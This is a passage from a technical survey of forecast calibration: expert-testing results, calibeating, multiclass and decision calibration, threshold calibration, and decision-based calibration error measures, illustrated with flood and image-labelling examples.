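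Some tests get around this result, but they have limitations. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test in which the weather record encodes large numbers and their factors. An ignorant forecaster could pass only if it could factor such numbers, which is thought to be too slow to be practical. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart's *cross-calibration* test instead compares forecasters, checking whether each is calibrated on the days when a rival gives a particular forecast. On the river, the first forecaster always says 0.5, but floods come on 90 percent of the days when the third forecaster says 0.9, so the first fails. The third passes because the first says 0.5 every day, so looking only at those days leaves the third's record unchanged. This test requires a well-informed rival.

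### What follows for experts and for users

Researchers who study how to test experts treat these results as a warning. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski 2015) surveys results in which someone who knows only the test, and nothing about the process behind the data, can pass it. Foster and Vohra think Sandroni's theorem undermines the idea that data alone can verify a theory.

Foster and Hart agree that calibration cannot identify experts, but they argue that it is still valuable to people who use forecasts. In their example, a traveller arrives in a new city and hears the chance of rain. The locals may have learned from experience which forecasts mean they need an umbrella. The traveller has no such experience, but if the forecasts are calibrated, a personal rule such as "take an umbrella above 70 percent" works in every city and on every visit.

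In one account, a large online retailer's sales forecasts were not calibrated, and the staff who placed orders had learned to buy more than the forecast amounts. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced the old one, the company lost money until the staff stopped ordering extra.

These two positions are compatible. A household can't use calibration to decide which forecaster to choose, but once it has chosen a calibrated one, it can use the stated probabilities without adjusting them, even if the forecaster is ignorant.

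*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) recommends using the Brier score to compare forecasters, because a forecaster can't get it to zero without knowledge. But there is no fixed threshold for a good score, because the best attainable score depends on how predictable the weather is.

### Correcting an informative forecaster

A forecaster who knows a lot about the weather could use the gap method to become calibrated, but would have to discard that knowledge. *Calibeating* is about how to avoid this. In Foster and Hart's opening example, it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. One forecaster says 100 percent on odd days and 0 percent on even days, and another always says 50 percent. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25. A third says 75 percent on odd days and 25 percent on even days. This forecaster is miscalibrated, but separates rainy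 days from dry ones perfectly and has a Brier score of 0.0625, all of it calibration loss.

After the fact, anyone could correct the third forecaster by replacing 75 with 100 and 25 with 0. Foster and Hart show how to make the correction day by day. Each time the forecaster says 75 percent, the corrector instead announces how often it has rained so far after that forecast. The first time a forecast appears, the corrector has to guess. With a guess of 50 percent, the corrector loses 0.25 on each of the first two days and nothing after that, catching up with the original forecaster on day 8 and staying ahead from then on.

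Foster and Hart call this "calibeating", because the corrector beats the other forecaster's Brier score by that forecaster's calibration loss. They prove that it works in the long run for any weather and any forecaster who uses a limited set of forecasts. The method requires no randomising and, like any recalibration, adds no knowledge.

The corrected forecasts may be miscalibrated, since the running frequencies can drift. A second method fixes this by running a separate randomised calibration procedure for each value of the original forecast, one for the days when it was 75 percent and another for the days when it was 25 percent. The resulting forecasts are calibrated and keep all the information in the original ones.

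### Other scoring rules and regret

Every decision problem defines its own proper scoring rule, so a guarantee for the Brier score alone might not help a particular user. Foster and Hart show in *Proper Calibeating* that the calibration guarantee carries over to all bounded proper scoring rules. The calibration loss under any such rule is at most a constant times the square root of the calibration loss under the Brier score, so if the Brier one goes to zero, the others do too. They also show that a user's regret from trusting the forecasts, measured by the full version of swap regret, equals the calibration loss under the scoring rule that her decision defines. The no-regret guarantee therefore holds for forecasts made one at a time, with no assumptions about the weather.

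Calibeating a forecaster on the Brier score does not guarantee better decisions. Foster and Hart's pair of calibrated forecasters, mentioned earlier, is a counterexample because their ranking depends on the scoring rule. Over ten days, half of them rainy, the original forecaster says 0.2 on five days, one of which is rainy, and 0.8 on the other five, four of which are rainy. The new forecaster correctly says 0 or 1 on four days and says 0.5 on the other six, half of which are rainy. The new forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16. But if each rainy day brings a flood that causes damage of 10, and a neighbour can prevent the damage by putting up a barrier for 5, she would lose an average of 3.5 a day using the original forecasts and 4 using the new ones, counting both damage and barriers.

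The new forecasts lose some of the information in the original ones. On the six days when the new forecast was 0.5, it rained every time the original forecast was 0.8 and never when it was 0.2. Foster and Hart's remedy is *complete calibeating*, which requires the new forecasts to be calibrated within every combination of original and new forecast. Running a separate calibration procedure for each original forecast achieves this, up to a small error that depends on how fine the procedure's scale is.

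The simpler correction, based on running frequencies, works for scoring rules that change smoothly with the forecast, but it can fail badly for someone with a sharp threshold. Suppose dry days and floods alternate, starting with a dry day, and the original forecaster gives the same forecast every day. The corrector guesses 0.5 on the first day. After that, the running frequency of floods is below 0.5 before each flood and exactly 0.5 before each dry day. If the neighbour raises her barrier at 0.5 or above, she pays 5 on every dry day and loses 10 in every flood. Her losses average 7.5 a day, compared with 5 if she left the barrier up all the time.

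Complete calibeating rules this out. Apart from the same small error, a user who trusts the new forecasts does as well in the long run as she would with any fixed rule based on both forecasts, so she can ignore the original forecaster whatever decision she faces.

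## What can be promised when there are many possible outcomes?

The forecasts so far have mostly concerned events that either happen or don't, but many users face more than two possible outcomes. A dermatologist may have to choose between seven diagnoses for a skin lesion, and a program that labels photographs may have 1,000 labels. The optimality guarantee still holds if the forecast is distribution calibrated, meaning that among all cases given the same full list of probabilities, each outcome occurs as often as forecast. This is nearly impossible to check when there are many outcomes, so researchers have looked for weaker conditions that still protect the people who use the forecast.

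### Why full calibration needs so much data

Checking distribution calibration directly means collecting a separate sample of cases for each possible forecast and counting the outcomes in each sample. If a forecaster rounds every probability to the nearest tenth, there are 11 possible forecasts for a yes-or-no event, 66 for three outcomes and 8,008 for seven.

With dozens of outcomes, rounding probabilities to tenths is too coarse, because most would round to zero. If every forecast instead assigns zero probability to half of the outcomes and equal probability to the rest, there are about 138 billion possible forecasts with 40 outcomes and about $10^{23}$ with 80.

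Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) prove in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that no test can avoid this exponential growth. They compare two worlds. In the first, each time a forecast comes up, the outcome is drawn at random from the stated probabilities, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. In the second, a single random draw fixes the outcome for each forecast, and the same outcome follows every time that forecast comes up. These forecasts are badly wrong, because with 40 outcomes they give a probability of 1/20 to something certain. But a tester cannot tell the two worlds apart until some forecast comes up twice. As in the birthday paradox, where 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday, a repeat among $N$ equally common forecasts takes roughly $\sqrt{N}$ cases. That is about 370,000 cases for 40 outcomes and 330 billion for 80.

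### Confidence and classwise calibration

The usual way out is to check only part of the forecast. *Confidence calibration* looks at the most likely outcome and ignores the rest:

$$\Pr\big(y = \text{top outcome} \mid \text{top probability} = v\big) = v.$$

Suppose a river forecaster now distinguishes shallow floods from deep ones and gives the same forecast every day.

| | Dry | Shallow flood | Deep flood |
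|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Actual frequency | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A forecast gives every day a 60 percent chance of being dry, a 30 percent chance of a shallow flood and a 10 percent chance of a deep one. It is confidence calibrated because its top outcome, "dry", occurs on 60 percent of days, but shallow floods actually occur on 10 percent of days and deep floods on 30 percent. A household can buy sandbags for 2 a day, which prevent damage of 10 in a shallow flood and are useless in a deep one. Going by the forecast, it expects shallow floods to cost 3 a day without sandbags, so it buys them every day. Shallow floods would actually cost only 1 a day, so the household loses 1 a day by buying sandbags. A neighbour could pay 4 a day to prevent damage of 20 in a deep flood. She expects to lose only 2 a day without protection, so she goes without it and loses 6 a day.

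*Classwise calibration* would catch both errors, because it checks each outcome's probability separately:

$$\Pr\big(y = k \mid p_k(x) = v\big) = v \quad \text{for every outcome } k.$$

With three outcomes, calibrating the probability of each one also calibrates the probability of any pair, since a pair's probability is one minus that of the third outcome. This isn't guaranteed with four or more outcomes. Gopalan and colleagues point out that the probabilities for "cat" and "dog" can each be calibrated while their sum is not. The table shows how this can happen with four equally common groups of pictures.

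| Group | Forecast for cat, dog, car, ship | Actual frequencies | Animal, forecast | Animal, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The forecast for "cat" is 0.4 in both group 1 and group 2. Cats appear in 50 percent of the pictures in group 1 and 30 percent of those in group 2, and the average of 40 percent matches the forecast. The forecasts pass the same check for every label and every value. Yet someone who only wants to know whether a picture shows an animal gets wrong probabilities for three of the four groups.

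### Decision calibration

Zhao and colleagues start from the users instead of the probabilities. Let $\delta$ be a rule that turns forecasts into actions, and let $\hat y$ be an imaginary outcome drawn from the forecast. For a given class of loss functions, the forecast is *decision calibrated* if

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\delta(p(x)), \hat y)] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(\delta(p(x)), y)]$$

for every loss $\ell$ in the class and every rule $\delta$, with the same actions, that is the best response for some loss in the class. The left side is the average loss that a user can compute from the forecasts alone. The right side is what she will actually lose.

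This definition gives every user in the class two guarantees. Her estimate of her own average loss is correct, and she cannot do better by using the decision rule of anyone else in the class. The second guarantee holds because her own rule has the lowest loss according to the forecasts, and the forecasts are right about the average loss of both her rule and the other user's.

Suppose an archivist sends animal pictures to a zoologist. She loses 9 for each picture she sends needlessly and 11 for each animal she fails to send, so her threshold is 9/20, or 0.45. With the forecasts in the table, she sends groups 1, 2 and 3. Her expected average loss of 3.25 per picture is correct because the errors in group 1 cancel those in groups 2 and 3. If she instead used the rule of someone with a threshold of 0.6, she would send only group 1 and lose an average of 2.75, but the loss calculated from the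 forecasts would be 3.75. The forecasts are therefore not decision calibrated for the class of all users with two actions, even though they predict the loss from her own rule correctly.

Zhao and colleagues prove that each older form of calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for some class of users.

| Form of calibration | Users it serves |
|---|---|
| Confidence | Those who name an outcome or decline to answer, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed smaller loss for declining |
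| Classwise | Those who say yes, say no or decline to answer about a single outcome, with their own costs for false alarms and misses |
| Distribution | Everyone |

Classwise calibration protects the river household, which acts on the probability of a single outcome, a shallow flood. Neither classwise nor confidence calibration protects the archivist, who needs the combined probability of a cat or a dog. Full calibration protects every user, even those with an unlimited number of possible actions. Few people have that many options, so Zhao and colleagues consider all users who choose among at most $K$ actions, whatever their losses.

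### Correcting a forecast for users with few actions

The expected loss from each action is linear in the forecast probabilities. A user's best response therefore divides the set of possible forecasts into at most $K$ regions with flat boundaries, one for each action. Within a region she always does the same thing, so she predicts her loss correctly if the average forecast there matches the actual frequencies. If $y$ stands for a list with a 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others, the total mismatch for a rule $\delta$ is

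$$\sum_{a=1}^{K} \big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}\big[(y - p(x))\,\mathbf{1}\{\delta(p(x)) = a\}\big] \,\big\rVert.$$

The forecast is decision calibrated for all $K$-action users exactly when this is zero for every division into $K$ regions with flat boundaries. The recalibration algorithm of Zhao and colleagues reduces the mismatch step by step:

1. Find the division with the largest total mismatch.
2. In each of its regions, subtract the average forecast from the actual frequencies.
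3. Add that difference to every forecast in the region, adjusting the result if it is no longer a valid set of probabilities.
4. Repeat until the largest mismatch is below a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$.

For the pictures and two actions, the largest mismatch comes from separating group 1 from the rest. In group 1, cats and dogs are each 0.1 more common than forecast, and cars and ships are each 0.1 less common, so the first round changes that group's forecast to the correct 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0. In the other groups, it lowers the forecast for each animal by about 0.033 and raises the forecast for each vehicle by the same amount. The probability of an animal in groups 2 and 3 falls from 0.5 to 0.433, which is below the archivist's threshold, so she now sends only group 1. She loses 2.75, as the new forecasts predict.

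Each round lowers the average squared error by at least $\varepsilon^2/K$. The error cannot fall below zero, so the number of rounds is at most proportional to $K/\varepsilon^2$. Apart from sampling error, the correction never increases the squared error.

The algorithm needs relatively little data because, with $C$ outcomes, $K \times C$ numbers completely describe the $K$ flat-sided regions. The regions therefore cannot fit every chance pattern in a sample, and one sample gives accurate averages for all possible divisions at once. In the proof, the estimation error for $N$ cases is proportional to $K^{3/2}C/\sqrt{N}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so doubling the number of outcomes takes about four times as many cases to keep the error the same. In the earlier example of full calibration, going from 40 outcomes to 80 took almost 900,000 times as many.

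The first step requires a search through all possible divisions, which can take too long to compute. Gopalan and colleagues show that even with two actions, this kind of correction almost certainly cannot run in time polynomial in the number of outcomes. Their proof rests on a standard assumption about which problems are hard for computers. Zhao and colleagues replace the sharp boundaries with gradual ones so that a program can improve the division in small steps, but they cannot guarantee that it finds the worst division.

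Gopalan and colleagues propose a weaker condition, *projected smooth calibration*, that avoids sharp boundaries. For any set of outcomes, such as all animals, it keeps the total forecast probability close to what some perfectly calibrated forecaster would assign. For a fixed tolerance, the time to check it grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes, but the exponent increases as the tolerance shrinks.

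### Skin lesions and photographs

Zhao and colleagues tested their algorithm in 2021 on neural networks that are now outdated. One network sorted pictures of skin lesions from the HAM10000 dataset into seven conditions with about 90 percent accuracy. In an example based on medical knowledge, a hospital used the forecasts to decide whether to treat each patient. Its actual losses were generally much higher than the forecasts implied, but after recalibration the actual and implied losses almost matched.

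The researchers then drew 500 loss functions at random, each with three actions. Recalibration reduced both the average and the largest gap between predicted and actual loss. It reduced them more than Dirichlet calibration, a standard method that adjusts the whole list of probabilities with one fitted formula. The decisions improved only slightly, and accuracy rose by about 0.4 percent.

The ImageNet experiment used 40,000 photographs for recalibration and 10,000 for testing, and varied the number of categories from 10 to 1,000. At 1,000 categories, the algorithm still narrowed the gap between predicted and actual losses, but by less, and it needed more rounds and was more likely to fit chance patterns. Dirichlet calibration worked with 10 categories but deteriorated much faster than the algorithm as the number grew. Accuracy rose by 0.3 percent on average. The gains were mostly in how well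 users can predict their losses, and decisions did not get much better.

That is to be expected from the definition of decision calibration. A forecaster who gives everyone the long-run frequencies is decision calibrated for every class of users, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, so the condition does not reduce grouping loss. They also require that the algorithm not increase squared error, which prevents it from discarding what the original forecaster knew but adds no new knowledge about the cases. The definition covers only decision rules that use the forecast alone. Protecting a doctor who also considers the patient's age requires multicalibration.

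### Numerical outcomes

A hospital may want to forecast how many days a patient will stay. Because there are many possible outcomes, the forecast is a curve $F_x$ that gives, for each number of days $d$, the probability $F_x(d)$ that the stay lasts no longer than $d$. The usual standard for such forecasts is *average calibration*, which requires that 10 percent of stays fall below the forecast's 10 percent point, half fall below its median, and so on.

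Average calibration can fail badly for simple decisions. Suppose the forecast for half of a hospital's patients is a stay of 0 to 4 days, with every length equally likely, but they all leave within 2 days. The forecast for the others is 4 to 12 days, again with every length equally likely, but they stay 8 to 12. If the actual stays are spread evenly over those ranges, the forecasts are perfectly average calibrated, because the first group's stays fall in the lower half of their forecast range and the second group's in the upper half. Yet the hospital would expect only 50 percent of the first group's beds to be free after two days, when all of them will be.

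Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, consider users with two actions whose losses depend only on whether the outcome is above or below some cut-off $d_0$. A forecast meets *threshold calibration* if it stays average calibrated on the cases that such a user would single out:

$$\Pr\big(F_x(y) \le c \,\mid\, F_x(d_0) \le \alpha\big) = c \quad \text{for all } d_0,\ \alpha \text{ and } c.$$

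In the hospital example, the check fails because the patients given at most a 25 percent chance of leaving within two days are exactly those who stay longer than forecast. Sahoo and colleagues prove that all users of this kind predict their average loss correctly if and only if the forecasts are threshold calibrated. Their correction algorithm finds the $d_0$ and $\alpha$ with the largest error, splits the cases there, recalibrates each part with isotonic regression, and repeats.

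Sahoo and colleagues simulated 2,500 decision-makers, one for each combination of 50 cut-offs and 50 ratios between the losses from the two errors. On hospital stays and a standard protein dataset, threshold calibration reduced the gap between predicted and actual loss more than the other methods did. Average calibration hardly helped on the protein data. When the original forecasts came from a more flexible family of curves, attempting full distribution calibration widened the gap and worsened the decisions, probably because few cases had similar enough forecasts to learn from. They acknowledge that a forecaster who gives every patient the same curve, the overall distribution of stays, also passes their test.

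### More complicated losses and simpler checks

Some forecasts give only the average of a numerical outcome, which is enough if the loss is linear in that outcome. An investor who fears large losses needs more, because an average return of 5 could mean 5 every time or an even chance of 0 and 10. The forecaster can add averages of other quantities, such as the squared return, until the loss is linear in all of them together. But this may require very many averages, or even infinitely many.

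Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* that if users always choose the best action, even checking decision calibration with a list of $m$ averages takes a number of cases at least proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. They avoid this by assuming that users respond smoothly, choosing each action with a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta \times \text{predicted loss}}$. Such a user mostly picks the better action but is nearly indifferent when two are close, so a tiny change in the forecast no longer flips her decision. The number of cases needed then depends on the tolerance $\varepsilon$ but not on $m$. It grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^6$ for a version of the older algorithm adapted to finite samples, so halving the tolerance takes 16 times as many cases instead of 64.

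In *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025) propose a weaker guarantee that is much easier to check. They sort cases by the payoff a user expects from acting on the forecast. For every interval of expected payoffs, they take the difference between the average expected payoff and the average actual payoff, and multiply it by the share of cases in the interval. The largest result is the *utility calibration* error. For a single user, the amount of data needed to estimate this error does not grow with the number of outcomes. Measuring it would have revealed the archivist's problem before any correction, because she expects to lose 1.8 on each picture in group 1 but loses nothing.

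Hegazy and colleagues tested recalibration methods on a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network, using ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They measured the largest error over payoffs that depend either on a single category or on whether the right answer is among the network's top few.

| Method | Largest utility calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.124 | 0.225 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.054 | 0.228 |
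| Temperature scaling | 0.045 | 0.216 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.026 | 0.213 |
| Correcting the worst error repeatedly | 0.022 | 0.216 |

The last method had an advantage because it was fitted to the same payoffs used in the test. No method was best for every kind of user. Vector scaling, which adjusts each category with its own parameters, did best for payoffs based on the rank of the right answer and worst for payoffs that attach a fixed value to each outcome. When utility calibration error is low, a user can tell how well her current way of acting will turn out, but she may not be taking the best action.

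Errors can also cancel when labels are arranged in a tree, such as groups of diseases that divide into mild and severe forms. A model may overstate the chance of a disease group and understate the chance of its severe form, so that the expected benefit of treatment comes out right. In *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026) split the total error into one part for each branching of the tree and check the parts separately to find which probabilities need correcting.

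### Acting cautiously on a partly calibrated forecast

Users often have to accept a forecast's calibration as it is. For yes-or-no events, Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, ask how to act if each forecast may be off by up to $\alpha$, and choose the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret. This threshold differs from the ordinary one only when the ordinary one is within $\alpha$ of 0 or 1. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and a user's ordinary threshold is 0.06. At a forecast of 0.02, the true frequency could be anywhere from 0 to 0.12, so acting and not acting have the same worst-case regret. She should therefore act whenever the forecast is 0.02 or higher.

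Kiyani and colleagues extend this caution to many outcomes and to forecasts that pass only some calibration tests. Each test is a function $h_i$ of the forecast, and the forecast passes if its errors average to zero when weighted by $h_i$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_i(p(x))\,(y - p(x))\big] = 0.$$

Many different sets of actual frequencies may be consistent with the tests. A cautious user looks for the rule with the highest average utility in the worst of these possible worlds. Let $\text{val}(q)$ be the best expected utility she could get if the true frequencies were $q$. Kiyani and colleagues prove that at a forecast $v$, she should act as if the frequencies were

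$$q^*(v) \in \arg\min_q \Big[\text{val}(q) + q \cdot \sum_i \lambda_i\, h_i(v)\Big],$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ are chosen so that the distorted forecasts $q^*$ still pass the tests. She takes the best response, as before, but to a distorted forecast that is as unhelpful to her as the tests allow.

The household by the river has a barrier that costs 4 to raise and prevents damage of 10. Suppose it hears forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 equally often but knows only that their overall average, 0.5, is right. If it trusted the forecasts, it would raise the barrier only on the 0.7 days. Floods could then come on all of the 0.3 days and none of the 0.7 days, and it would lose an average of 7. The distorted forecast is 0.5 every day, so a cautious household always raises the barrier and never loses more than 4. With no tests, it would prepare for the worst outcome.

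Kiyani and colleagues find that the user's caution disappears all at once, rather than gradually, when the forecast passes one test for each of her actions. The test is that the average forecast matches the actual frequencies among the cases where she takes that action. Each action has a region of forecasts that lead her to take it, and the worst case is then a world in which the frequencies in each region equal the region's average forecast. Because the regions have flat boundaries and no dents, that average lies inside the region, so her best response to it is the action she was already taking. Passing further tests doesn't change her best response. One forecast can serve several users if it passes the tests for each of their decisions.

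Trusting the forecast gives the archivist the best guarantee, but a better rule may still exist. Before the correction, the forecasts already passed the tests for her own two actions, so trusting them was the best cautious rule and guaranteed her a loss of 3.25. Sending only group 1 would in fact have led to a loss of 2.75. But if those tests were all she knew, group 1 might have contained no animals and groups 2 and 3 might have been 90 percent animals, in which case sending only group 1 would have led to a loss of 7.75.

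Kiyani and colleagues tried the cautious rule on two forecasting problems, using small neural networks trained to minimise squared error. This training makes the errors uncorrelated with the forecasts, so the forecasts pass one calibration test without further adjustment. In one problem, a bicycle-sharing service chose among three staffing levels from forecasts of daily riders. In the other, an investor chose among three levels of investment from forecasts of Californian house prices. The table gives average utility, so higher is better.

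| Outcomes | Bicycles, trusting | Bicycles, cautious | Housing, trusting | Housing, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst case for the trusting rule | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |
| Worst case for the cautious rule | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |

Caution lowered utility on the recorded outcomes by about 2 percent for bicycles and 4 percent for housing. It raised worst-case utility from 0.393 to 0.410 for bicycles and from 0.155 to 0.164 for housing. The researchers constructed the bad cases to be as harmful as the test allowed, so the results don't show how often a real user would encounter one. The theory also assumes a finite number of actions and a utility that is linear in the outcome.

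A change in the mix of cases alone can make a forecast fail these tests. The archivist's loss estimate was right only because the error in group 1 offset the errors in groups 2 and 3. If group 1 disappeared, she would keep sending pictures from the other two, expecting to lose 4.5 on each but losing 5.4. Preciado (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, studies this problem for automatic controllers that use forecasts to plan ahead, and works out which extra tests would keep the loss estimates valid over a stated range of mixes. In a simulation, a correction aimed at the controller's own decisions lowered its loss by 2.6 percent, but a general-purpose correction of the same complexity lowered it by 3.2 percent and did better in all 200 repetitions.

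## How should remaining miscalibration be measured if decisions are what matter?

No real forecast is perfectly calibrated, so a user needs to know how much worse off she will be for trusting an imperfect one. The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages the gaps between forecast and observed frequency, regardless of where those gaps fall relative to her decision threshold.

Suppose two more forecasters work on the river. The timid forecaster knows each day's type but forecasts 0.7 on type A days, when the chance of a flood is 0.9, and 0.3 on type B days, when it is 0.1. The bluffer does not know the type and tosses a coin each morning to choose between 0.7 and 0.3, so floods follow each forecast half of the time. For both forecasters, each forecast differs by 0.2 from how often floods follow it, so both have an expected calibration error of 0.2.

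When protection costs 4, the household raises the barrier if the forecast is 0.7 and leaves it down if the forecast is 0.3. Those are the right decisions with the timid forecaster. With the bluffer, leaving the barrier down costs 5 on average when raising it would have cost 4, so the household's swap regret is 0.5 a day. When protection costs 2, the timid forecaster is the worse of the two. The household raises the barrier every day with either forecaster, which is right with the bluffer. With the timid forecaster, it wastes 1 on every type B day, or 0.5 a day on average.

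### Two measures built from decisions

A user who knows her own losses and has a record of outcomes can estimate her own swap regret. A forecaster who serves strangers needs a figure that covers all of them. Hu and Wu propose *calibration decision loss*, the most that any user could gain from recalibrating the forecast before acting on it:

$$\text{CDL} = \max_{u}\; \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[u(a^*(c(x)), y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[u(a^*(p(x)), y)\big] \Big).$$

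Here $c(x)$ is again the observed frequency of the outcome among cases that received the same forecast as $x$. The maximum is over all decision problems with any number of actions and payoffs $u$ between 0 and 1. For a single problem, the difference in brackets is the full version of swap regret.

Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, use a weaker comparison. They ask how much better a user would have done if the forecaster had simply announced the long-run frequency $\bar y$ every time:

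$$\text{UCal} = \max_{u}\; \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[u(a^*(\bar y), y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[u(a^*(p(x)), y)\big] \Big).$$

External regret, the gain from switching to one fixed action, cannot exceed calibration decision loss, because a user who knows the frequency in each level set does at least as well as one who knows only the overall frequency.

We can find these values for the two new forecasters by considering a user who either guesses whether a flood will come, earning 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or passes and takes a fixed payment. If the payment is just over 0.7, the timid forecaster's subscriber always passes, although guessing would be right 90 percent of the time. If it is just under 0.7, the bluffer's subscriber always guesses and is right half of the time. Each subscriber loses almost 0.2 on average, and no decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1 can make either lose more than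 0.2.

| | Timid | Bluffer | First (always 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Calibration decision loss | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| U-calibration error | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Household's swap regret, price 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Household's daily cost, price 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4 |

Only U-calibration distinguishes the timid forecaster from the bluffer. The timid forecasts always lie between the overall long-run frequency and the actual frequency for that forecast, so no user would do better with a constant forecast of 0.5. But a U-calibration error of zero doesn't mean that a user can take the forecasts at face value.

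None of these measures includes grouping regret, as the last column shows. A forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency has no error under any of them, yet the household would pay 1.5 a day less with the timid forecaster.

Calibration decision loss is a worst-case measure. The household's losses range from 0 to 10, so a value of 0.2 guarantees only that its swap regret is at most 2 a day. Its actual swap regret was 0.5 a day or less.

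### How the measures relate

Hu and Wu show that

$$\text{ECE}^2 \;\le\; \text{CDL} \;\le\; 2\,\text{ECE},$$

where ECE is the expected calibration error. For the upper bound, suppose a forecast is off by $\varepsilon$. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the user misjudges the expected payoff of any action by at most $\varepsilon$. She may overrate the action she takes by $\varepsilon$ and underrate a better one by the same amount, which costs her at most $2\varepsilon$. The lower bound comes from the user whose loss is the Brier score. Her regret is the average squared error, which is never less than the square of the average error.

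Expected calibration error can be much larger than calibration decision loss. Suppose 10,000 forecasts are spread evenly over the hundred values 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1, and the observed frequency is off by 0.1 at almost every value. The expected calibration error is then about 0.1. A user with a threshold of 0.5 makes mistakes only when the forecast is within 0.1 of it, about a fifth of the time, and many of those mistakes do little harm because the observed frequency has barely crossed the threshold. If she earns 1 for each correct guess and 0 otherwise, her swap regret is at most about 0.02. Hu and Wu prove that calibration decision loss stays about this small, up to a logarithmic factor, if $T$ forecasts are spread over about $\sqrt{T}$ values and a value used $n$ times is off by at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$. When the errors are larger than that, the two measures can be equal, as they are for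 the timid forecaster and the bluffer.

A good Brier score is no substitute for either measure. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, half of the events happen, and a forecaster who says only 0 or 1 is right 80 percent of the time. The Brier score is 0.2, better than the 0.25 for always saying 0.5. In the umbrella problem, a soaking is a loss of 0.9 and carrying the umbrella needlessly is a loss of 0.1. Someone who trusts this forecaster gets soaked on 10 percent of days and carries the umbrella needlessly on another 10 percent, for an average loss of 0.1 a day. Carrying it every day would have reduced the average loss to 0.05. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper scoring rule has this problem, so grading forecasters by one rule cannot protect all users.

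### Why thresholds are enough

The maximum in both definitions covers infinitely many decision problems, but each problem breaks down into threshold decisions. When a user best-responds, her loss is a proper scoring rule, and her expected loss is the lowest of several straight lines, one for each action.

Suppose the household can also buy sandbags for 1, which halve the flood damage. Doing nothing costs $10p$ on average, sandbags cost $1 + 5p$, and the barrier costs 4. The lowest of the three has bends at 0.2 and 0.6, and

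$$\min(10p,\; 1+5p,\; 4) \;=\; 2 + 5p \;-\; 2.5\,|p - 0.2| \;-\; 2.5\,|p - 0.6|.$$

The straight-line part, $2 + 5p$, represents a loss that depends on the weather but not on the forecast, so it cancels out of any regret. Each remaining term has one bend and corresponds to one threshold decision. The household can spend 1 on sandbags to save 5 in a flood, which is worthwhile when the probability of a flood is above 0.2. It can then spend 3 more on the barrier to save the other 5, which is worthwhile when the probability is above 0.6. Its regret in the original problem is the sum of its regrets in these two decisions.

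More actions add more bends to the curve, and a smooth curve such as the Brier score's is the limit of curves with many small bends. Bounded payoffs limit the total weight of the bends, so a forecast that does well at every threshold also does well in every decision problem with bounded payoffs. Kleinberg and colleagues show that checking only single-threshold rules gives the U-calibration error to within a factor of two. Hu and Wu use the same decomposition into single-threshold rules for calibration decision loss.

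### How quickly can a forecaster reduce the error?

A forecaster who randomises can become calibrated against any sequence of outcomes, but the average error takes time to shrink. Researchers track this using the total error over $T$ rounds, which is $T$ times the average. The table shows how the total grows with $T$, leaving out constant factors.

| Measure | Best known guarantee | Proven lower limit |
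|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | $T^{0.6629}$ | $T^{0.5439}$ |
| Calibration decision loss | $\sqrt{T}\log T$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| U-calibration error | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Smooth calibration error | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |

The difference comes from how many distinct values the forecaster uses. With $m$ evenly spaced values, rounding adds an average error of about $1/m$. If each value is used for $T/m$ forecasts, chance moves the observed frequency by about $\sqrt{m/T}$. Expected calibration error includes both in full, and the best compromise, $m = T^{1/3}$, gives a total of about $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ forecasts. For a threshold decision, only forecasts within $\sqrt{m/T}$ of the threshold matter, so the average loss from chance is about $\sqrt{m/T} \times \sqrt{m/T} = m/T$. The forecaster can then use $\sqrt{T}$ values, which reduces the total to about $\sqrt{T}$. Nobody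 can do better, because a user guessing fair coin tosses will often fall about $\sqrt{T}$ short of her expected score by chance.

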